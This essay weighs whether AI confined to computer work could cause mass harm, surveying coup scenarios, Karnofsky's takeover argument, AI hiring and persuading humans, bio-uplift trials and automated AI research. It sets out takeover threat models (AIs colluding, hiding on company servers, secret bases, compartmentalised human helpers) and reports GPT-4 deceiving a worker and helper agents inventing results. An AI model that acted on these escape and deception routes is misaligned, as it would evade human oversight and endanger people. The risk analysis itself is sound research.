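The cost of much government and military work is a poor measure of its importance. The table shows which parts of seven strategic functions run through computers and which do not.

| Function | What runs through computers | What still needs people or factories |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Reading intercepted messages, studying satellite images, breaking into networks | Recruiting informants, building and launching satellites |
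| Finance | Making payments, trading, moving and hiding money | Officials and courts, who can freeze accounts |
| Logistics | Predicting needs, ordering supplies, planning routes | Drivers, dockers and mechanics |
| Planning | Comparing options, running simulations, writing orders | Leaders who approve the plan, and people on the spot who report what is happening |
| Command | Sending orders, tracking units, selecting targets | Soldiers who obey, and crews who arm and repair the weapons |
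| Propaganda | Writing, translating, making videos, choosing audiences | Owners of media companies, who can block it, and trusted people who repeat it |
| Weapons design | Calculation, simulation, guidance software | Materials, test sites and factories |

Planning and propaganda are almost entirely digital. Much of military command is too, because officers in a modern headquarters spend their days reading reports and sending messages. An AI that did this work for them could direct armed force without having weapons of its own, as long as soldiers accepted its orders as genuine and lawful. Finance also matters for the other activities, since money can pay people to do them.

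Weapons design depends most on the physical world. The Manhattan Project spent about 4% of its money on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and more than 80% on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Better designers might have found a cheaper way to make these materials, but they would still have needed the plants. The obvious exceptions are weapons that consist largely of software, such as malware or a guidance program that makes a cheap drone accurate.

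Most of the middle column is staff work. An AI that could do all of that work would give its owner something like a general staff, an intelligence service and a ministry of information, but no troops.

### Seizing power without a staff

People who try to take over a state usually need the cooperation of many others. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and his allies occupied Berlin with several thousand soldiers. Civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank refused to give them money, and a general strike stopped the trams and cut off water and electricity. Kapp fled after four days.

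Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group trying to seize power could use AI systems to do the work of officials, analysts and officers who might otherwise refuse to take part. The group could run thousands of copies of these systems, and a copy trained to obey would not resign or talk to a journalist.

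They describe three dangers. A head of government or a company could openly replace staff with AI loyal to him alone. Somebody could secretly build a loyalty into systems that the government and the army later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than their opponents. The people best placed to do these things are heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

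AI that was good only at digital work would have solved some of Kapp's problems. It could have drafted his decrees, run his ministries and, if it controlled the payment system, paid his soldiers, but it could not have driven the trams or kept the waterworks going.

AI that could act only through a computer would have been little use to the leaders of the August 1991 Soviet coup. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they already had plenty of staff. The coup collapsed within three days, after an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Armies and security forces still consist mostly of people, and better plans or propaganda would not necessarily have changed those officers' minds. A group whose power comes from its AI also depends on the people who guard its data centres and supply them with electricity.

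One answer is that the group need not replace its soldiers if it can watch them closely enough. Soldiers can refuse an order much more safely when many refuse together, and they have to communicate to arrange that. East Germany's secret police used about 90,000 employees and even more informants to watch 16 million citizens. AI could read every message in a country with a tiny fraction of that staff. But this mainly helps those who already govern, because they have access to the telephone networks and the power to arrest people, which outsiders planning a coup lack.

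With enough drones, a ruler would also need fewer soldiers willing to shoot. Russia and Ukraine use drones in enormous numbers, and software can now guide some of them through the last part of an attack without a pilot. But people still have to build, charge and arm the drones, and a drone cannot search a house or run a police station.

Digital autonomy therefore seems most dangerous when used by someone who already has legal authority or armed supporters and lacks only willing officials. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election fits that description better than the head of an AI company. A successful coup could lead to mass harm, as dictatorships often have, but a person would still control the AI. If the AI had aims of its own, it could later take control, because it would have replaced many of the people who might have noticed and stopped it.

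### Economic share and danger

An AI's economic usefulness is a poor guide to the harm it could do, as GPT-6 Astra's results show. The model fails almost four out of five freelance projects, but it broke through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run it completed. A company should take the model very seriously as a security threat, even if it would still be wise to hire a person to make an animated advertisement.

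A small sector can matter more to the danger from AI than a large one. Computer and mathematical occupations make up only about 3% of American jobs, but the people in them maintain systems that nearly everyone else depends on. The specialists who could design a new biological weapon are too few to appear in any economic statistic. Education, by contrast, is a huge sector, and Dingel and Neiman classified 83% of its jobs as possible to do from home. AI that took over all of those jobs would be very disruptive, but it would not give anyone a new way to kill people.

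Amdahl's law is also less reassuring about attacks than about economic output. An economy has to repeat its slow steps every day, so they constantly limit how much it produces. Someone planning mass harm may have to complete the slow steps only once, and can spend months on them.

Physical work matters much more if the AI has to keep operating for a long time, because power stations and factories then have to be kept running. Much of that work is among the two thirds of tasks that Epoch classified as impossible to do remotely.

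## Can an AI get physical work done through people?

An AI without a body might get people to do physical work for it. RAND listed the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping as one of its requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He says anyone who would worry about them should also worry about an equally large population of AIs.

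### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky does not assume superintelligence. He also leaves aside why AIs would attack people and asks only whether they would win. His argument has five premises:

1. An AI can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do.
2. Training the AI takes so much more computing power than running it that the developer can at once run several hundred million copies for a year.
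3. The copies earn enough money to buy more hardware and multiply.
4. They work together against people.
5. They secure a base that people cannot shut down, and produce robots and weapons there.

He assumes an ability much broader than digital autonomy, since remote workers also negotiate with suppliers and calm angry clients. Today's agents still fail most freelance projects, so his argument is about AI that does not exist yet.

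The number of copies comes from an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, and Karnofsky assumed that the AI would arrive around 2036. Current prices suggest far fewer copies. At the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy, a billion dollars would keep about 12,000 agents working round the clock for a year, a workforce the size of a large company's. But prices fall quickly, and an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day.

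Money is probably the easiest thing for such AIs to get. They could steal it, as hackers did from Binance, or earn it. Karnofsky mentions trading on financial markets, though millions of equally good traders would compete away most of one another's profits.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the premise that AIs would work together, but most of those agents were copies of one model and were trying to pass the same test. Rival companies' AIs might have much less in common. Karnofsky correctly replies that a balance of power between companies is no protection if AIs everywhere side with one another, but he assumes that they would.

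One objection to the last premise is that people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky answers that human allies could buy land and rent computers in their own names, so the base would look like ordinary private property. AIs could also hide their activity on a company's own servers. He expects, though, that by default people will already have put AIs in charge of many robots and weapons.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* adds the difficulty that people would see a conventional robot industry growing and attack it before it was finished. The essay's solution is for the AI to secretly take over one country through a human puppet and build the robots there, instead of at a secret base. Karnofsky's base could start smaller, and he thinks it might soon be dangerous enough to deter an attack, as many small countries are. In either version,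 the first physical steps depend on human helpers unless people have already given the AIs robots.

### Paying people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman. More than 776,000 people have signed up, according to platform figures cited in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but there is much less work available. Semafor reports a little over 11,000 advertisements, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

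Semafor reported that an AI agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. The errand was trivial, but the agent did what Karnofsky's argument requires, which is to recognise a physical problem and pay someone to fix it.

Most of the demand may still come from people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the advertisements and found that 99 had come through the software connections that agents use. JURIST points out that even then, the agent usually works for a company or developer. Mehta and Deshkumar also identified six kinds of abuse on the site, including impersonation and credential fraud.

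An AI can hire couriers and machine shops by email, without a special website. Larger purchases are harder because they usually require a company, a bank account and a person who can sign. Bengio and colleagues also found that models could not reliably pass identity checks. One human partner could solve these problems for an AI, which is why allies matter so much in Karnofsky's account.

### Persuading and deceiving them

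*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders, with four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted people's agreement, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI shifted it.

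| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it did no better than those who had been coached. Accuracy mattered less than quantity, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

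In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

These effects fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. In an earlier study, 36% to 42% of the effect on opinions remained after one month, as The Decoder reports. This decline would be a serious problem for an AI that needed loyal allies for years, though it would hardly matter if the AI needed someone for only an afternoon.

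Recruiting a helper means getting someone to act, which is different from changing their opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations that averaged seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

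That last result is the most worrying under Karnofsky's argument, because an AI looking for allies would not have to persuade the average person. It could talk to millions and look for the few who already half agreed. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, and the researchers paid their participants, so the experiments show very little about whether an AI could talk somebody into a serious crime.

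Restricting the best models would not remove this ability to persuade people. In research described by the University of Oxford (2025), small, widely available models became as persuasive as the largest ones after extra training. The university notes that people's unwillingness to sit through long conversations may limit the effect outside experiments. The AI Security Institute has reported little evidence of large-scale malicious persuasion using such systems.

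A deceived helper does not have to share the AI's aim or even know about it. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved a puzzle designed to keep out bots. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters had faked his colleagues. People planned that fraud, but the employee followed instructions from computer-generated images and voices.

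### Giving an AI authority

An AI with authority over staff has less need to persuade or lie, because employees generally do what their employer asks. OpenAI has tried a version of this in biology. A model chose changes to a routine laboratory method, scientists ran the experiments, and the model used the results to choose the next changes. Nobody intervened in its choices. The method became 79 times more efficient in that set-up.

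Agents do less well when they have to direct messier work. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), agents read the records of real laboratories up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, then decided what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their weakness may be in judging what matters. Some of their choices may also have been reasonable alternatives, since the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided.

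Most other tests are tidier than this. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* acknowledges that benchmarks based on figures from published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. Automated laboratories also still need staff to fix their robots, as Sisson (2026) describes in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*.

Authority is nevertheless the most powerful of these means. It gives an AI trained people and a working laboratory or factory, which would be hard to assemble one freelancer at a time. Managers can revoke this authority, but only if they notice a reason to.

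### Can an AI supply skill as well as instructions?

A willing helper may still be unable to do the work because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and do not write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak divide tacit knowledge into judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, manual and visual skills, and knowledge spread across a team. They argue that people overestimate the barrier because they treat these as one. Beginners can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years.

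On written and computer-based tests, AI overcame much of this barrier in 2025. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%, often bringing them close to or above expert level. AI gave no advantage on one task, for which everyone received the key scientific paper.

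Such tests do not show whether a beginner can do the work by hand. A small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), uses the term "real uplift" for AI help that makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to measure this, a randomised trial.

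The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers provided the materials but no instructions.

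Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI helped somewhat. Participants who had it got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Of those with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial probably would not have detected even a doubling of the odds of completing them. The results are therefore compatible with moderate help, but hard to reconcile with the idea that a chatbot can give beginners the skills of a virologist.

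Most experts had expected AI to help more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results beforehand. The median guess was that 27% of participants would succeed with AI and 12% without it. Virologists' guesses were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have had a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. After seeing the results, the group's median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

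### Why expert scores did not produce expert hands

This is partly because experts write the test questions. They use the right terms and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. Two fifths of the participants with AI never sent it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

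The AI also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. They found that only 29 people with AI had used the right materials with a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded, though the 29 may simply have been the most capable participants. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had chosen the right materials, which made poor manual skill seem to be the main problem, but many of those outside the 29 had failed before their manual skill made any difference.

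Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might have a different result. However, the forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in 2026, though they answered before this analysis appeared. The trial is good evidence about the models of 2025 but gives little reassurance about those of December 2026.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, reached a similar view in his METR essay on its lessons. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running, so he suggests running such trials about twice a year rather than before every release. He considers the trial's $1.9 million cost less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such trials. He also wants researchers to start on harder trials, such as testing whether AI helps teams of experts develop something new, because the trial with beginners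 addressed only one kind of threat. Trials may underestimate AI if participants are slow to learn to use it, and he does not treat trials as a substitute for other evidence. He advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

The trial also left out some of the difficulty, since nobody had to buy materials, set up a laboratory or avoid attracting attention. On the other hand, an AI would not have to train a beginner to do its laboratory work. American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related subjects each year, and some of those graduates take contract work. But people skilled enough to do dangerous work are also the most likely to recognise that it is dangerous.

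### How many helpers can keep a secret?

Helpers notice things, talk to their friends, refuse and make mistakes. If each of *n* helpers has the same independent chance *q* of exposing a plan, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is 1%, the plan stays secret about 90% of the time with ten helpers, 37% with a hundred, and almost never with a thousand.

The reply is that most helpers would see only an ordinary job. A courier does not ask why a customer wants a parcel, and an electrician who wires a warehouse seldom wonders who owns it. If each such helper had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the plan, the chance that none of a thousand helpers would expose it is about 90%.

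People have carried out terrible acts, apparently without knowing what they were doing. In 2017 two women smeared poison on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died. They said they thought they were taking part in a video prank. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

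Both cases also show the limits of the reply. North Korean agents had to recruit the women in person and be at the airport. The Manhattan Project had a wartime government to enforce its secrecy, and Soviet spies learned about the bomb anyway. Someone who sees only one parcel may suspect nothing, but a bank, a customs officer or a company's security team can connect many small transactions. The odds of each person being caught are also not independent, because one arrest can lead the police to everyone else.

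Malaysian police arrested both women within days, but Kim was already dead. A plan for mass harm might likewise need only a few helpers for a short time, and exposing it afterwards would not undo the harm. But for lasting control over people, the AI would need a great many workers just to keep itself running, and they would have to carry on after finding out what they were working for.

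## How much of AI research can AI do on its own?

Research on language models is done almost entirely on computers, so an AI doing it would not need to recruit couriers or laboratory staff. The indirect route depends on how much of this research agents can do without people.

A research project has roughly five parts: choosing a question, designing experiments that could answer it, writing the code, running the experiments while fixing whatever breaks, and judging what the results mean. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model ignores instructions late in a long conversation. She has to think of a test that separates forgetting from, say, confusion between two instructions, program it, get it running on rented chips, and decide whether a difference of three percentage points means anything. If it doesn't, she has to choose between improving the test and abandoning the idea. Agents are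 now very good at programming and at keeping experiments running, but much less reliable at choosing questions, designing experiments, and judging results.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) measures automation by what would happen to a field's output if all the people in it stopped working. Farm output, for example, would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters cannot run a farm by themselves. AI reaches adequacy in a field when output would fall by less than 100%, however slowly the machines then work. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would, even if people are still better at many important tasks. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

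In April 2026 Cotra thought AI had not quite reached adequacy in AI research. She expected that if teams of agents replaced every researcher and engineer, they would get hopelessly stuck within weeks. But she thought adequacy was very close, and said she would not be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. Probably nobody would notice that AI had reached adequacy, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

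In the same essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps two years after that. AI would then supply the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with thousands today, and she thought this would bring supremacy within another year. She places full automation somewhat beyond parity, at the point where the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed.

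### Writing code and running experiments

The gains are easiest to see in programming. Anthropic says its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic admits that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A more informative measure is Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, which rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

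Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some code for training an AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The task is verifiable, so a model can try a hundred changes and keep the fastest. But Anthropic does not necessarily train its real models 52 times as fast, since its engineers had presumably already removed most of the waste from the code they use every day.

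Agents can also design experiments if someone has already set the measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including improving the training of a small language model and using a weaker model to train a stronger one.

AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, a leading conference on language research accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. But acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. In two experiments, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

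### Two attempts at open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review what the agent wrote. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas, or characters, that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model may fail when the data change, for example if a hospital trains it on adult patients and then starts admitting children. The task was to design a way to detect such changes. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to pay for the model, extra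 computing power for experiments, and full access to the web.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. One of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Before the runs, the core team asked its co-authors what they expected, and 9 of the 11 who answered thought the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

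Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1. The agent looking for a way to detect changed data had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a huge leap".

The team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs and found five failings.

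- **Poor judgement about what good research requires.** The agents dismissed promising hypotheses after tests on small data sets, which they had picked by hand or generated artificially. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** When a reviewer found a flaw, the agents added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiment.
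- **Failure to start again.** One agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and never returned to the search, although it had days left.
- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents spent less than half of their money for the model, and stopped early with papers that fell short of their own standard.
- **Drifting from instructions.** Both papers broke the conference's page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

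The agents' response to criticism is the most interesting of these because they had plenty of good advice. A copy of the model reviewed each draft, seeing only the finished paper, and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. It raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but also trivial ones, and it was too lenient overall. The model was therefore better at recognising weak research than at improving it.

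This matters for the indirect route because if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts to train agents, much as it now uses automatic checks on code. That would make open-ended research partly verifiable. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers were judging quality or would have rejected anything. Another AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight.

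The team found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the agents' papers. Helper agents had invented or misreported results in five cases, but the agent in charge caught the error each time.

### How much weight two papers can bear

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses a sample of only two papers, which the team acknowledges is tiny. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Some of the core team are known for thinking that AI will not soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and they say this could have affected how they designed the test and read the results. They recruited co-authors with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or reasoned badly, and they say they would like opponents on the core team in future.

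These biases probably did not determine the outcome, because the agents' own reviewer also thought the papers should be rejected. A better objection is that the agents had only six days, whereas the original authors worked for months and used far more computing power. But the agents left much of their budget unspent, and the reviewers complained more about which experiments the agents chose than about how many they ran.

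Different software around the model might have helped, and two thirds of the surveyed co-authors thought the software might explain a failure. The team therefore repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent found a real data set, whereas Claude had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it otherwise failed in much the same way. It also made the opposite mistake with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost nothing for writing the paper.

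The hardest objection to answer is that these are no longer the best models. The team could not test the stronger Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the paper. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. Until somebody does, their results describe agents from the summer of 2026.

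### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even if agents cannot do research alone, they may make human researchers much faster. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating this. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

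Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the scores of the company's best models rose before and after October 2025.

| Comparison | Speed of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
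| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks at Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of its apparent acceleration is not real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The higher figure also depends on models that outsiders have never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace.

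Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, that would mean AI alone had raised the speed of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But researchers at the company described "signs of life", which suggested to them that such contributions might come soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to messier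 work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. METR took no payment, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected much acceleration, which is a modest reason to believe METR. But METR depends on AI companies for access and says that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

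In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version of the report, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The central estimate there was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

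### From double the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling is a much bigger change than it seems. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If each normally contributes half of the growth and the contribution of computing power stays the same, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
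2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives these equal weight, the rate of improvement is proportional to √(*L* × *K*), where *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. If *K* is no larger than it would have been anyway, a doubling requires 4 times the labour and a tripling 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore puts the present figure at perhaps 10.

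On this view, it is as if each researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for every calendar day. That would be worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because people working on the same project get in each other's way.

The result depends heavily on how much progress has sped up. If it had sped up by a factor of 1.4, as the data from all developers suggest, the same two calculations would give only about 2.5 to 3 times the labour, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. The equal weights are also a guess.

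Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to her estimate, but this is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of the company's staff and found that it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questioned a reported gain of 4 times, and suggested that a third party interview the staff instead.

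### Proofs that a computer can check

While agents were failing to write a decent conference paper, AI was solving some of the hardest problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, The New York Times reports in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one chooses true or false for many variables so that a long list of short conditions all hold. It stated that the time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, and one of the company's internal models found the central algorithm with no human input.

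In November OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One is a fast algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under many simple constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. The number of steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in high dimensions.

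People contributed more to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Lean also verified OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its disproof of the Hirsch conjecture. People could know that all three results were correct without a panel of experts judging whether they were interesting or well argued.

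People had also chosen all these problems long before. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had established that a proof would be valuable. The results are therefore not evidence against Toby Ord's point that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions.

### Why the evidence points both ways

The difference between a Lean proof and a conference paper explains much of the conflict. If an agent makes a mistake in a proof, Lean rejects the faulty step and the agent can try something else, thousands of times if necessary. In the shadow evaluation, nothing stopped the agent from generalising from a handful of failed signals. Its AI reviewer told it the paper was weak but gave it no test for when the paper had become good.

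METR and Kirgis and colleagues also measured different things. METR studied a company in which people and AI work together, while the shadow evaluations left agents alone for six days. Agents may make researchers much more productive even if they cannot do the research alone. At Anthropic, a researcher who knows which experiment she wants can now have it coded and running within hours, because she supplies the judgement the agent lacks.

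How much further this can go depends on how much of the work is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues admit they do not know. Under Amdahl's law, Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up can be right only if no more than a tenth of the researchers' original work still proceeds at its old pace. Choosing questions and judging results must then either have been a small part of the job or have become much faster too. If judgement takes up a third of a researcher's time and AI does not speed it up, the gain cannot exceed threefold, and her figure is too high.

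New evidence may not settle this quickly. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on automated AI research. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), warns that people with opposing expectations may be able to explain the same observations. For example, a doubling of benchmark progress suggests to Cotra that research is close to running itself, while a sceptic can see the rapid gains he predicted on tasks that a program can mark.

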